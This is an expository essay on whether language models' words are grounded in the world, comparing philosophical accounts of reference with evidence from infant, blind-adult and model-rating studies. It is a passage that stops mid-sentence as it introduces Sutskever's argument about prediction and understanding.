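Two people need communicative grounding when one says that her new car is a lemon. A model can interpret "lemon" as a bad car, and can generate a clarifying question if the meaning is unclear. Bender and Koller would say that it still has no communicative intentions of its own. For epistemic grounding, a model can search a database, and some researchers regard its weights as a kind of database too.

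Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other four kinds connect "lemon" to something that also needs a meaning. A database entry about lemons is made of more words. Even a mental image of a lemon needs something to make it an image of lemons and not just a yellow patch. Harnad had partly conceded this when he wrote that internal copies of what the eye receives don't mean their objects any more than a camera's image does. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant, but thinks nobody has yet shown how a language model could have it.

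Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant called a sensorigraph to separate reference from the senses. Millions of people receive one at birth, and it records everything they see, hear, feel and do. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network's representation of "lemon" would have rich connections to sourness and squeezing, but the network would have learned them from recordings of people's lives, without ever touching a lemon.

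The example shows fairly well that links to sensory data don't guarantee a link to lemons. It is weaker evidence that a model can do without links to sensory data. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but they regard this as a difference of degree.

### Inheriting a name

People refer to Aristotle all the time, though nobody alive has met him. On the account that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous, somebody gave Aristotle his name, and speakers have passed it on to one another ever since. A student who half-listened to a lecture and thinks Aristotle was a Roman general has a false belief, but it is still a belief about Aristotle. She refers to him because of where she got the name, whatever she believes about him.

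Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. A model's training text contains "Aristotle" because people used the word for Aristotle, so the model may inherit the reference as the student did, though neither has ever seen him. Steffen Koch makes a similar argument for names and certain general terms. On this account, a model could refer to lemons without having seen one.

A sceptic might reply with a story by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawls across some sand and happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill's face. The ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has no connection to him. If the line spelled "Churchill", it wouldn't refer to him either. On the sceptic's view, a model's sentences are like the ant's line, and only the people who read them supply the meaning.

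The likeness in the sand is an accident, but a model writes "Churchill" because people wrote about Churchill. This difference matters most to Mandelkern and Linzen, and it is why the comparison fails. Typing nine letters at random would produce his surname about once in 5.4 trillion attempts. A model asked who led Britain in 1941 produces it nearly every time, and it would produce another name if someone else had led Britain then and people had written about that person instead.

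A photocopier is a hard case for the view that a model refers to Aristotle because its use of his name traces back to people who wrote about him. A photocopier prints "Aristotle" for the same reason, and the word on the copy refers to him, but nobody thinks the photocopier refers to anyone. Kripke's account requires each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Koch relies instead on a mechanism that preserves reference from the training text to the output. This is a good argument that the words in a model's answer refer to Aristotle, but it doesn't show that anything inside the network refers to him, which a belief about him would require.

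### What a state was selected to track

Coelho Mollo and Millière's own account is about the network's internal states. Drawing on mainstream theories of how brain states come to be about things, they set two conditions for a state to be about something. The state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have given the system that state because carrying the information helped the system succeed.

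Smoke meets only the first condition. It carries information about fire, but nothing selected it for doing so, and it can't be mistaken. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution kept them because detecting edges was useful. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it has failed to do what it was selected for, so it can misrepresent what is there. A theory of belief has to allow for misrepresentation, because beliefs can be false.

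In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a language model might meet both conditions. People see, squeeze and taste lemons and then write about them, so text carries information about lemons to the model. Post-training can supply the selection. If some internal state leads a model to answer correctly that lemon juice curdles milk, training that rewards correct answers strengthens that state because lemon juice does curdle milk.

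They suggest more cautiously that predicting text may sometimes be enough to connect a model's words to the world, even without post-training. Their best evidence comes from board games. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using a probe, researchers could read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Freire and colleagues add that changing this internal record of the board changed the moves the network predicted. Training therefore seems to have produced a state that tracks the board because tracking it helps to predict moves. The result may not extend very far, because the rules of Othello constrain the next move much more tightly than facts about lemons constrain the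 next word of a recipe.

Another of Putnam's stories is a problem for this account. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth had the same thoughts when they said "water", but Putnam concluded that they were referring to different liquids.

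Now suppose that Twin Earth's lemons are a different species that nobody there can tell from ours. Its people have written the same texts as ours, letter for letter, and engineers on both planets train identical networks on them in the same way, so the two models end up with the same weights. On the selection account, one model has a state that represents lemons and the other a state that represents the lookalikes, because their training texts were written about different fruits. Putnam's view has the same consequence for people, so this isn't a reason to reject the account. But it means that no probe could establish what a state refers to, since a probe reads only the network's activations.

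A more serious problem is that it's hard to say what training selected the state to track. The model would have received the same rewards whether the state tracked lemons, anything that looks and tastes like a lemon, or whatever people call a lemon in writing. Philosophers have long had the same difficulty with frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small, dark, moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model's states may track features that don't match any human concept.

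When people rate a model's answers during training, its words may also come to reflect the raters' opinions. If most raters think that lemon juice cures colds, training will reward the model for agreeing. Checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as running a program to see whether it works, tie the reward more closely to the facts.

Some robots are trained on images, language and records of movement together. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. If such a robot learns to pick up lemons, its training favours states that help it grasp one. Attaching a finished language model to a robot body, with separate software to control the arms, wouldn't have this effect, because the model's states would still come from its original training. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

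Their account may be too broad. One reader of the post objects that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers so that those states guide successful behaviour. A controller that keeps an oven at the right temperature would then have a state that represents temperature. Supporters of the account can accept this, since they don't claim that reference amounts to having a mind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding is good for if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding would let an internal state be right or wrong about lemons, as a belief about lemons must be.

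### Whether the pattern of relations is enough

According to a structural theory of reference, the relations among a model's representations could connect its words to things in the world. Red is more like orange than like green, and people's use of the three words partly reflects this. If a model's representations of colour words are related to each other as the colours are, that shared structure may make the representations about colours.

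Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick that found such patterns in GPT-3. Patel and Pavlick gave the model some colour words with the numerical codes computers use for them, such as 255, 0, 0 for red. It was then good at producing the right codes for other colour words. They also drew small grid worlds out of text characters and gave GPT-3 a few examples of words for directions. It could apply what it had learned to directions it hadn't been shown, even when they rotated the worlds.

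The same structure can fit many different worlds. Suppose a model has learned the exact distance between every pair of cities in a country, but nothing else about where they are. It could draw a map with all the distances right, but the map might be upside down or a mirror image, because turning, flipping or sliding a flat map leaves every distance on it unchanged. Fixing three cities that aren't in a straight line settles the position of all the others. The few examples given to GPT-3 served a similar purpose by showing which way was north in that particular world. So a structure needs a few fixed points, much as the dictionary's reader needs a few words she already knows.

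The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper problem in 1928, in an objection to Bertrand Russell. A map of distances specifies that the relation between the cities is distance. But if any relation is allowed, a pattern among ten words will fit any ten objects, because however the words are paired with the objects, some relation among the objects has the same pattern. That relation may be a meaningless list of pairs, and nothing in the pattern rules this out.

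Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of representations, and something has to explain why a model has one that suits our world. A language model has one because people who live in this world wrote its training text. But this explanation relies on what caused the pattern of representations, so the pattern alone isn't enough to connect the model's words to the world. Freire and colleagues add that two networks can have similar internal patterns while responding to different properties of their input.

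### Borrowed meaning

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the strongest recent case against grounding in language models. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue in it that models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. In their view, people have already connected words to the world by seeing and handling things, and by holding one another accountable for what they say. A model uses the text these people produced, so any grounding its answers have belongs to the people who wrote that text.

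Floridi and colleagues set this out as a diagram with two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. On one route, the person consults reliable human writing and interprets it. On the other, the person asks a model and interprets the reply. The model's answer is sound if

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

where *h* is the person's situation, including what the person already knows and wants to find out. The left side is the set of claims that the person reads in the model's answer, and the right side is the set that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. When Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that the airline didn't have, it added a claim to the left side that wasn't on the right. Floridi and colleagues count every such claim as a hallucination.

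Their diagram also has an arrow for experience that runs straight from people to the world, and the model's route has no such arrow. On their account, a model learns only that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that it is. Pictures, search results and sensor readings don't change this, on this view, because they reach the model as more content to process. This is essentially Searle's answer to the robot reply.

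The diagram shows what Floridi and colleagues think, but it doesn't prove them right, because they decided where to put the arrows. They class the results of tools as content, which their framework defines as written by humans. That is an odd label for the reading an agent gets from an online thermometer, since nobody wrote it. They say that even robots process representations and lack the kind of access to the world that human experience provides. But a brain also works on signals from its sense organs, and the reader who raised the industrial controller asks how the chemicals in our skulls come to mean anything. If the answer is conscious experience, the argument is about consciousness, and a model's state might still track lemons without consciousness.

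Floridi and colleagues' point about responsibility is harder to dismiss. Other people can ask someone who says that snow is white for her reasons, and may blame her if she is careless with the truth. Floridi and colleagues argue that a model makes no commitments of this kind, and that the people who use it are responsible for what they do with its output. This is a real difference between models and adults, but it is less clear that reference depends on it. A two-year-old who points at a lemon and says "lemon" seems to refer to it well before anyone holds him responsible for what he says.

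Rhee's argument amounts to a reply to Floridi and colleagues, though Rhee doesn't mention them. Rhee agrees that models don't refer as people do and that any reference they have comes from human practice. It would depend on a chain that runs from the world to what people do in it, then through language and training text to the model's weights, and finally to its activations and output. Floridi and colleagues treat this dependence as a reason to deny that the model has any grounding, while Rhee argues that it could give the model a limited, derivative kind of reference.

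Rhee also objects to picturing reference as a single hook between a word and a thing. Nobody can inspect the image that another person has of Paris. People judge that someone is referring to the city because she can answer questions about it, accept corrections and tell it apart from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile, and argues that training can build something like it in a network. Each training step compares the right word with all its competitors. If *z* is the score that the network gives a word before turning its scores into probabilities, the slope of the loss for that score is

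∂*L*/∂*z* = *p* − 1 for the word that came next, and *p* for every other word,

where *p* is the word's probability. Suppose that after "A lemon tastes" a model gives "sour" a probability of 0.6, "sweet" 0.3 and "salty" 0.1, and the text continues with "sour". The slopes are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Training therefore pushes the score of "sour" up and the other two down, with three times as much pressure on "sweet" as on "salty". Over many passages, these comparisons can teach a network to distinguish lemons from oranges in much the way that people's writing does.

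Some of Rhee's evidence comes from inside models. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. The network receives the name as several tokens, so it must have combined them into something that works as a unit. In BERT, an older model, another team found individual neurons that contribute to particular facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Rhee thinks these neurons matter because the same fact can be expressed in differently worded sentences, so the network isn't relying on one fixed phrase.

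These findings make it hard to argue that a model handles only meaningless symbols. They don't refute Floridi and colleagues, who allow that a model's internal states may track features of the world but call this tracking "parasitic" on human grounding. Rhee calls much the same thing "derivative reference". Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that a model differs substantially from animals and people because it depends completely on people's contact with the world.

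In Yudkowsky's example, the two people arguing about the falling tree expected the same recording and disagreed only about the word "sound". Rhee likewise agrees with Floridi and colleagues that models learn from human text, lack human experience and have internal states that correspond to things in the world. Much of their dispute seems to be about whether the word "reference" should cover borrowed reference.

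Floridi and colleagues differ from Rhee over why models make things up, which could lead to different predictions. Floridi and colleagues say that hallucinations are unavoidable because a model without grounding can't distinguish what is plausible from what is true. This is a rather weak prediction because it gives no rate and would still hold if errors became steadily rarer. Rhee suggests that many hallucinations happen when a model activates the wrong profile, especially where the training data are incomplete or wrong. If so, a model should often confuse little-known people who share a name, and researchers should be able to correct some of its answers by suppressing the wrong profile and strengthening the right one.

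## How people's beliefs are tied to the world, compared with models'

Rhee and Floridi's group agree that whatever connection a model's words have to the world comes through people. People make some of their own connection to the world by looking at and handling things, starting before they can talk.

### What infants expect

In 1985 the psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-old infants a screen that swung backwards, like a drawbridge, towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen swung through the space the hidden box should have filled than when it stopped at the box. Psychologists usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise. Critics have replied that infants may simply find a screen that swings further more interesting, and looking time alone can't rule that out.

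Infants' behavior after seeing something impossible is harder to explain away. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed eleven-month-olds a toy that seemed either to pass through a solid wall or to hang in the air after leaving a shelf. The infants then preferred that toy to a new one. Those who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it on the tray, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. The friend with the rubber ball would probably drop it too if it hung in the air.

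These expectations also change with age. At about three months, infants seem to expect a box to stay up if it touches a platform anywhere. By about six and a half months, they expect it to fall unless enough of it rests on the platform. Nobody explained this to them, so they must have learned it from what they saw and did, or developed it as they matured.

### Learning from failed predictions

The standard formula for learning from surprise comes from Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972 to explain how animals learn that one event signals another. If a tone comes before a sip of juice, let *V* be how strongly the animal expects juice when it hears the tone. After each trial,

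*V* ← *V* + α(λ − *V*),

where λ is 1 if the juice came and 0 if it didn't, and α sets the speed of learning. With α = 0.3, the expectation rises from 0 to 0.30, then to 0.51, then to 0.66. Each step is smaller because each sip is less of a surprise. If the juice then fails to arrive, *V* drops to 0.46. This is exactly a step of gradient descent on half the squared error, so it is a close relative of the procedure that trains language models.

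Some brain cells behave much as the formula suggests. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and their firing dropped if the juice failed to come. The evidence is weaker for another implication of the formula, that an animal which already expects a shock from a noise will learn nothing about a light that comes on with the noise. Leon Kamin reported this effect in rats in the late 1960s, but in 2016 another group reported 15 failures to reproduce it.

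Predictive processing is a much more ambitious theory. On this view, the brain is a stack of levels, and each level constantly predicts the activity of the one below. Only the errors travel upwards, and what a person perceives is the set of guesses that leaves the smallest errors. The brain also weights each error by how reliable it is:

new estimate = prediction + *k* × (observation − prediction),  *k* = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₒ),

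where σ²ₚ and σ²ₒ are the variances of the prediction and the observation. Suppose a man walking home in fog expects his gate to be 10 metres away, and his eyes suggest 14. If each figure has a standard deviation of 2 metres, *k* is 0.5 and he should settle on 12. On a clear day his eyes might have a standard deviation of only half a metre. Then *k* is 0.94, and he should settle on about 13.8.

There is some good evidence that the brain predicts its sensory input. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a network that passed only prediction errors up to its higher layers, and trained it on photographs of natural scenes. Some of its units came to respond to short lines but less to long ones, as some cells in the visual cortex do. Georg Keller and colleagues later put mice on a ball in a virtual tunnel that moved as they ran. When the tunnel froze while a mouse was still running, some cells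 in its visual cortex fired strongly, as if signalling a mismatch between the motion it expected and what it saw.

Critics point out that many of the other results have simpler explanations. The brain responds more to an odd tone in a series of identical ones, but that may be because the cells that respond to the repeated tone have adapted to it. People often do combine a guess with an observation in roughly the proportions the formula gives, but a brain could do this without passing errors between levels. Critics also raise the "dark room" problem. If the brain works only to avoid surprise, it isn't clear why people don't shut themselves in a dark room and stay there. Supporters answer that humans expect to eat, move about and see other people, so a dark room would surprise them. This is reasonable, but if supporters can add whatever expectations the theory needs, it risks fitting any result.

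Alexander compares training on tokens with the way the brain learns. The comparison is well supported if he means only that people and animals learn from failed predictions, but it is much less certain that learning from failed predictions is most of what a brain does.

### Finding out by doing

Infants who drop the floating toy are running a sort of experiment, and older children do this more deliberately. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschoolers a box with two levers that made two toys pop up. Some children saw each lever pressed separately. Others only saw both pressed together, so they couldn't tell which lever did what. When offered a new box, the first group mostly moved on to it, while the second group kept playing with the old one. The second group seem to have noticed that they didn't know how the old box worked and that they could find out by pressing the levers.

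In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens could learn to guide their movements by sight just from seeing the right things. They kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a small carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the carousel round, while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. The kittens that had walked put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, but the passengers didn't until they had spent some time moving about freely. The experiment was on kittens, not people, and tested movement rather than belief, but it gives us a reason not to assume that a system which receives a recording of someone's experience learns what the person learned.

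### Episodes and other people's word

People also remember particular occasions. The friend may know that balls roll and also remember the afternoon when one rolled under the sofa. But people can learn facts even when their memory of occasions is poor. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, had been damaged early in life. They couldn't reliably say what had happened that day, but they had gone to ordinary schools and learned to read, and their general knowledge was within the normal range.

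Remembering how they learned something can also help people correct it. Someone who remembers hearing a rumour from her cousin can drop it when the cousin admits to making it up. But people often misremember how they learned things. Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked students how they had heard about the space shuttle *Challenger* explosion, the day after it happened and again about two and a half years later. A quarter of the 44 students got every major detail wrong the second time, and many were confident.

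Most of what people believe about anything distant, old or very small comes from other people. Nobody remembers being born, so people even learn their own birthdays from others. Children generally accept that germs exist without having seen any, but they are somewhat selective about whom they trust. If one adult calls a ball a shoe and another names things correctly, young children later prefer to learn new words from the accurate one.

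This weakens the contrast in Floridi and colleagues' diagram, which includes an arrow for experience for people but not for models. Their standard for a sound answer is support from reliable writing, not experience, so by that standard the person is relying on testimony too. The person can still go outside and look at the snow, which the base model can't do, but nobody checks most of what is in an encyclopaedia that way.

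### Colour without sight

The philosopher John Locke thought that testimony could not teach blind people about colour. He argued that a blind man might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but could easily suppose that "yellow" meant their texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested what 20 adults blind from birth knew about how animals look. Blind and sighted participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, skin texture and colour, and the researchers compared the two groups' piles. They also measured how easily sighted people put each feature into words, using an index that rises when people use fewer words and agree on them more.

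| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' piles | How easily sighted people describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, the easiest feature to describe, which suggests that they don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that they work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. For example, blind people treated bats as having the texture of mammals but the shape of birds. This method worked less well when an animal's kind was a poor guide to its appearance. Sighted people put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs in a texture group of their own, but blind people did not.

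An animal's colour is hard to work out in this way, because you can't infer that a polar bear is white unless you think about snow. But people can infer which things vary in colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* that blind and sighted people have similar intuitions about this, and both think two stop signs are more likely to match in colour than two cars. The blind participants less often knew the usual colour of a particular thing, but they made much the same inferences as sighted people about objects that were new to everyone.

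In a later experiment, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours an object is likely to have. They used 30 pairs of objects with the same shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers, where bright colours help one object do its job but not the other. The researchers compared each person's estimates with the average of a reference group of 40 sighted people. The correlation was 0.72 for other sighted people and 0.59 for blind people. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted individuals.

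The blind participants' estimates closely followed other people's ratings of how useful colour was to each object (a correlation of 0.82), and their explanations also appealed to usefulness. One said that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention, whereas a sighted person said that the ones at home were colourful. GPT-4 explained its estimate for the manual by saying that most of the manuals it had seen had a base colour, an accent colour and black text. It had presumably never seen a manual and was giving the kind of reason that people give, which doesn't tell us how it got the estimate. When Hauptman and colleagues looked at the difference within each pair, GPT-4's answers correlated with the blind group's at 0.6 but had no clear relation to the sighted group's.

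Some associations with colour seem to be weaker without sight. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from early in life judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

Locke was therefore wrong about what a blind person can know. Blind people know how colours relate to each other, which things have them, and often why. It doesn't follow that text alone would be enough for a model, because blind people can also hear and can touch objects such as fruit, books and cars. They have also talked all their lives with people who could see the things they were both holding. The experiments show that a person can do without one sense if the other senses and a lot of conversation make up for it.

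### What models recover from words

Models are a more extreme test because some have had no senses at all. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings that thousands of people had given in two earlier surveys. Seven of the questions were not directly about the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six asked how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, such as smell, and five asked about actions with a part of the body, such as the foot. The models got nearly the same instructions, but the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience" because the models had at first responded that they had no body.

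*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same study, gives the correlations between people's average ratings and those of the two OpenAI models.

| What the models rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory questions (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and actions (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
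| Foot and leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The 2025 version adds Google's PaLM and Gemini and compares each model with individual people. In 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory questions, it found no evidence that the model agreed with individual people less than they agreed with each other. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on actions, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text. Xu and colleagues therefore looked at where the newer models had improved. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the questions most closely related to sight. How closely a question related to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

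This is weak evidence that pictures helped, because GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in size, data and post-training, and OpenAI published few details. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4, from the same year, as trained only on text. Xu and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4 and take this as support for their general conclusion. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so its result is evidence against the view that GPT-4 needed pictures to do so well.

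### Newer models

Later research hasn't settled what pictures contribute. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models on more than 1,700 questions about the senses. Models that had learned from images did no better than text-only models, and the models did worst on questions about sight. In a much smaller experiment, *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) gave a model information from pictures about some words before training it on text alone. The effect lasted to the end of training, and the model improved on a test of what properties objects have.

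The closest thing to a replication with current models is *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), in which 21 models rated 751 nouns on 14 questions, including colour, touch, emotion and movement. The words and questions differ from Xu's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap on sensory questions had nearly closed. On those questions, Gemini 3 Flash's average correlation with people was 0.89 and Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.87. Over all 14 questions, the best model reached 0.76. The paper gives the human ceiling as 0.89 in its main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so the best model was either fairly close to it or almost at it.

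Movement was still a weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12 on it and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.39. The lack of a body doesn't seem to explain these low scores, because the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, a small model that also has no body, scored 0.69. There was also only one question about movement.

The models did far worse when nobody told them what to rate. Chlapanis and colleagues gave models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four things that came to mind for each, with "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example answers for "sympathy". The researchers sorted the answers into senses, feelings, social situations and verbal associations, then checked whether models used each category for the same words as people did. The best correlation between a model and people was 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings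 than people did. The people in this experiment had answered in German, which may account for a little of the gap, but a second experiment in English had a similar result, with no model scoring above 0.53 even for concrete words.

A model can therefore report how strongly people associate a word with emotion, but when it answers freely, it doesn't bring up emotion the way people do. This could be because it represents the word differently, or because post-training rewards answers that look useful in a list.

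*How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the ratings depend on training for the task. GPT-4o-mini can take images as input, but its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. After further training on human ratings of other words, it scored above 0.8 on seven of the eleven senses and actions. That training gave the model no new contact with the things the words refer to, and either brought out information it already had or taught it how people use the scale. Training on ratings presented as questions and answers helped very little, which suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the task.

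All of these ratings concern what people experience, and Xu and colleagues had to word the question that way to get an answer. If a model has beliefs, perfect scores would mean it has accurate ones about how much people experience flowers through smell. This is real knowledge about the world, but it is closer to what a blind adult knows about colour than to the infant's expectation that the toy will fall.

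### Six points of comparison

The differences between people and models depend a good deal on which kind of model one has in mind.

| | People | Base model | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of evidence | Senses, actions, other people's word | Text, often with pictures and sound | Also ratings in training and whatever the user supplies | Also the results of its own tool use |
| Ability to intervene | Can move, handle things and ask | None | Can ask the user | Can run programs, search and sometimes control machines |
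| When learning happens | Throughout life | In training, with brief adjustment to the text in its window | In training, and within a conversation | In training, and within a task |
| What enforces consistency | Having to act, and other people's objections | Only the log loss | Raters and checked answers | Tests and error messages, where there are any |
| What an error costs | Anything from nothing to death | A higher loss in training and nothing later | A lower rating in training; later the user pays | A failed task, and sometimes damage to the user's files |
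| What is remembered | Facts, skills and some occasions, often wrongly | Facts, mostly without their source | Also the exact text of the conversation, and any saved notes | Also a record of its actions until the task ends, and any saved notes |

A base model compares badly with a person on most of these. An agent is much more like a person on the first two, and its memory is in some ways better. It can reread its own error messages word for word, whereas the *Challenger* students couldn't look back at what they had written two years earlier. But once the task ends, the agent is worse off than Vargha-Khadem's patients, who forgot the day's events but could still learn facts about the world. People also learn from far less language than models do. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

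Acting on beliefs matters most for keeping them consistent. A woman who half believes that a bridge is closed has to take one road or the other, and will soon find out if she chose badly. A base model never has to choose, so GPT-2 could keep giving both Obama and Trump fairly high probabilities as president. Post-training pushes an assistant towards one answer, but only on the kinds of questions that someone thought to check.

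Perhaps the largest difference is in the consequences of an error. Log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the word that appeared, not on how much that word matters. Suppose a guide to mushrooms says that one species is "deadly" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.01. The loss is 6.6 bits, the same as if the guide had said "large" and the model had given that word 0.01. For a person deciding whether to eat the mushroom, the first mistake is more serious because it could be fatal. Developers can partly correct for this by rewarding accuracy about dangerous things in post-training, but they have to anticipate which mistakes matter. Evolution and painful experience have already made people sensitive to many of those mistakes.

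### Beliefs that people state but don't use

However, most mistaken beliefs don't harm the people who hold them. Someone who is wrong about the age of the universe will never suffer for it, and the same is true of most mistaken opinions about foreign policy. People can hold such beliefs for years without this affecting anything they expect.

The Dorze of southern Ethiopia told the anthropologist Dan Sperber that the leopard is a Christian animal and keeps the fasts of the Ethiopian church, which fall on Wednesdays and Fridays. If this belief had guided what they expected, they would have worried less about their livestock on those days. But Sperber found that they guarded their animals just as carefully on a Friday as on any other day.

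Sperber later distinguished intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. A person forms an intuitive belief by perceiving something, or by inferring it without effort, and then acts on it. A person holds a reflective belief because of another belief, such as that the elders say so or that the textbook is right. People can hold reflective beliefs without fully understanding them, as Yudkowsky's student does with "retropositional". Holding such a belief can still be reasonable. Most people who accept that *E* = *mc*² couldn't say what it would lead them to observe, but they are right to trust the physicists, whose own version of the belief predicts a great deal.

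The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen makes a related distinction between factual belief and religious credence. Factual beliefs guide behavior in every setting, even during pretend play. A child may call a mud pie delicious but won't eat it, because she still believes it is mud. Religious credences, in his view, guide people mainly in certain settings, such as ceremonies, and evidence doesn't easily change them. Some of his support comes from Rita Astuti and Paul Harris's research with the Vezo of Madagascar. The Vezo were more likely to say that a dead man's mind lives on when the story they heard was about his tomb and the ancestors than when it was about his corpse.

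Critics, including the philosopher Neil Levy, reply that ordinary factual beliefs also guide people in some settings and not others. Some religious people also risk their lives for their beliefs, for instance by refusing a blood transfusion. Van Leeuwen's distinction probably describes two ways of holding a belief better than it describes religion, since the way he associates with religion is just as common in politics. John Bullock and colleagues found that American Democrats and Republicans disagreed much less about factual questions, such as how the economy had done under a particular president, when they were offered a small payment for answering correctly or admitting that they didn't know.

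This makes it unfair to compare a model's worst answers with a person's beliefs about falling balls. An assistant that agrees under pressure that the Earth is flat might be like someone who has changed his mind about the road ahead, or like a Dorze farmer who says that leopards fast on Fridays. Sperber could tell whether the farmer acted on that belief by watching whether he still guarded his animals on Fridays. A similar test for an assistant would be to ask it to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago and check whether the route assumes a round Earth.

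## What accurate prediction shows about understanding

A person can predict a route correctly without understanding it. An assistant that plans the flight from Sydney to Santiago correctly should send it on a curve far south, towards Antarctica. A frequent flyer could draw the same curve from memory and still wonder why the pilot doesn't go straight across the Pacific. A navigator who predicts the same route also understands it, because they know that the curve is the shortest path on a globe and only looks like a detour on a flat map.

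### Explaining, applying and compressing

"Understanding" can mean at least three things here. One is being able to explain, as the navigator does by saying why the route curves, what the curve depends on, and how it would change if both cities were on the equator. Another is being able to apply the same principle to a new task, such as planning a flight from London to Los Angeles. A third is compressing many facts into few, as one rule about shortest paths can replace a whole book of routes.

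These abilities often go together in people, but it is possible to have one without the others. A carpenter may know how to brace an unfamiliar frame without being able to explain what keeps it rigid. A student may explain that the Moon's gravity causes the tides but be unable to work out from this why most coasts have two high tides a day. A zip program can compress a file but can't explain or apply its contents.

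Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use an example from the history of astronomy in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. A few numbers per planet could then replace years of observations and predict the planet's position very accurately. But Kepler's laws didn't explain why planets move this way, and they were of little use for anything except orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravity later explained the ellipses and also applied to tides and falling balls.

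### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever, who was then OpenAI's chief scientist, made his claim about prediction and understanding in a March 2023 interview with Patel. He gave a fuller version the same month in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, which a published transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), records. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

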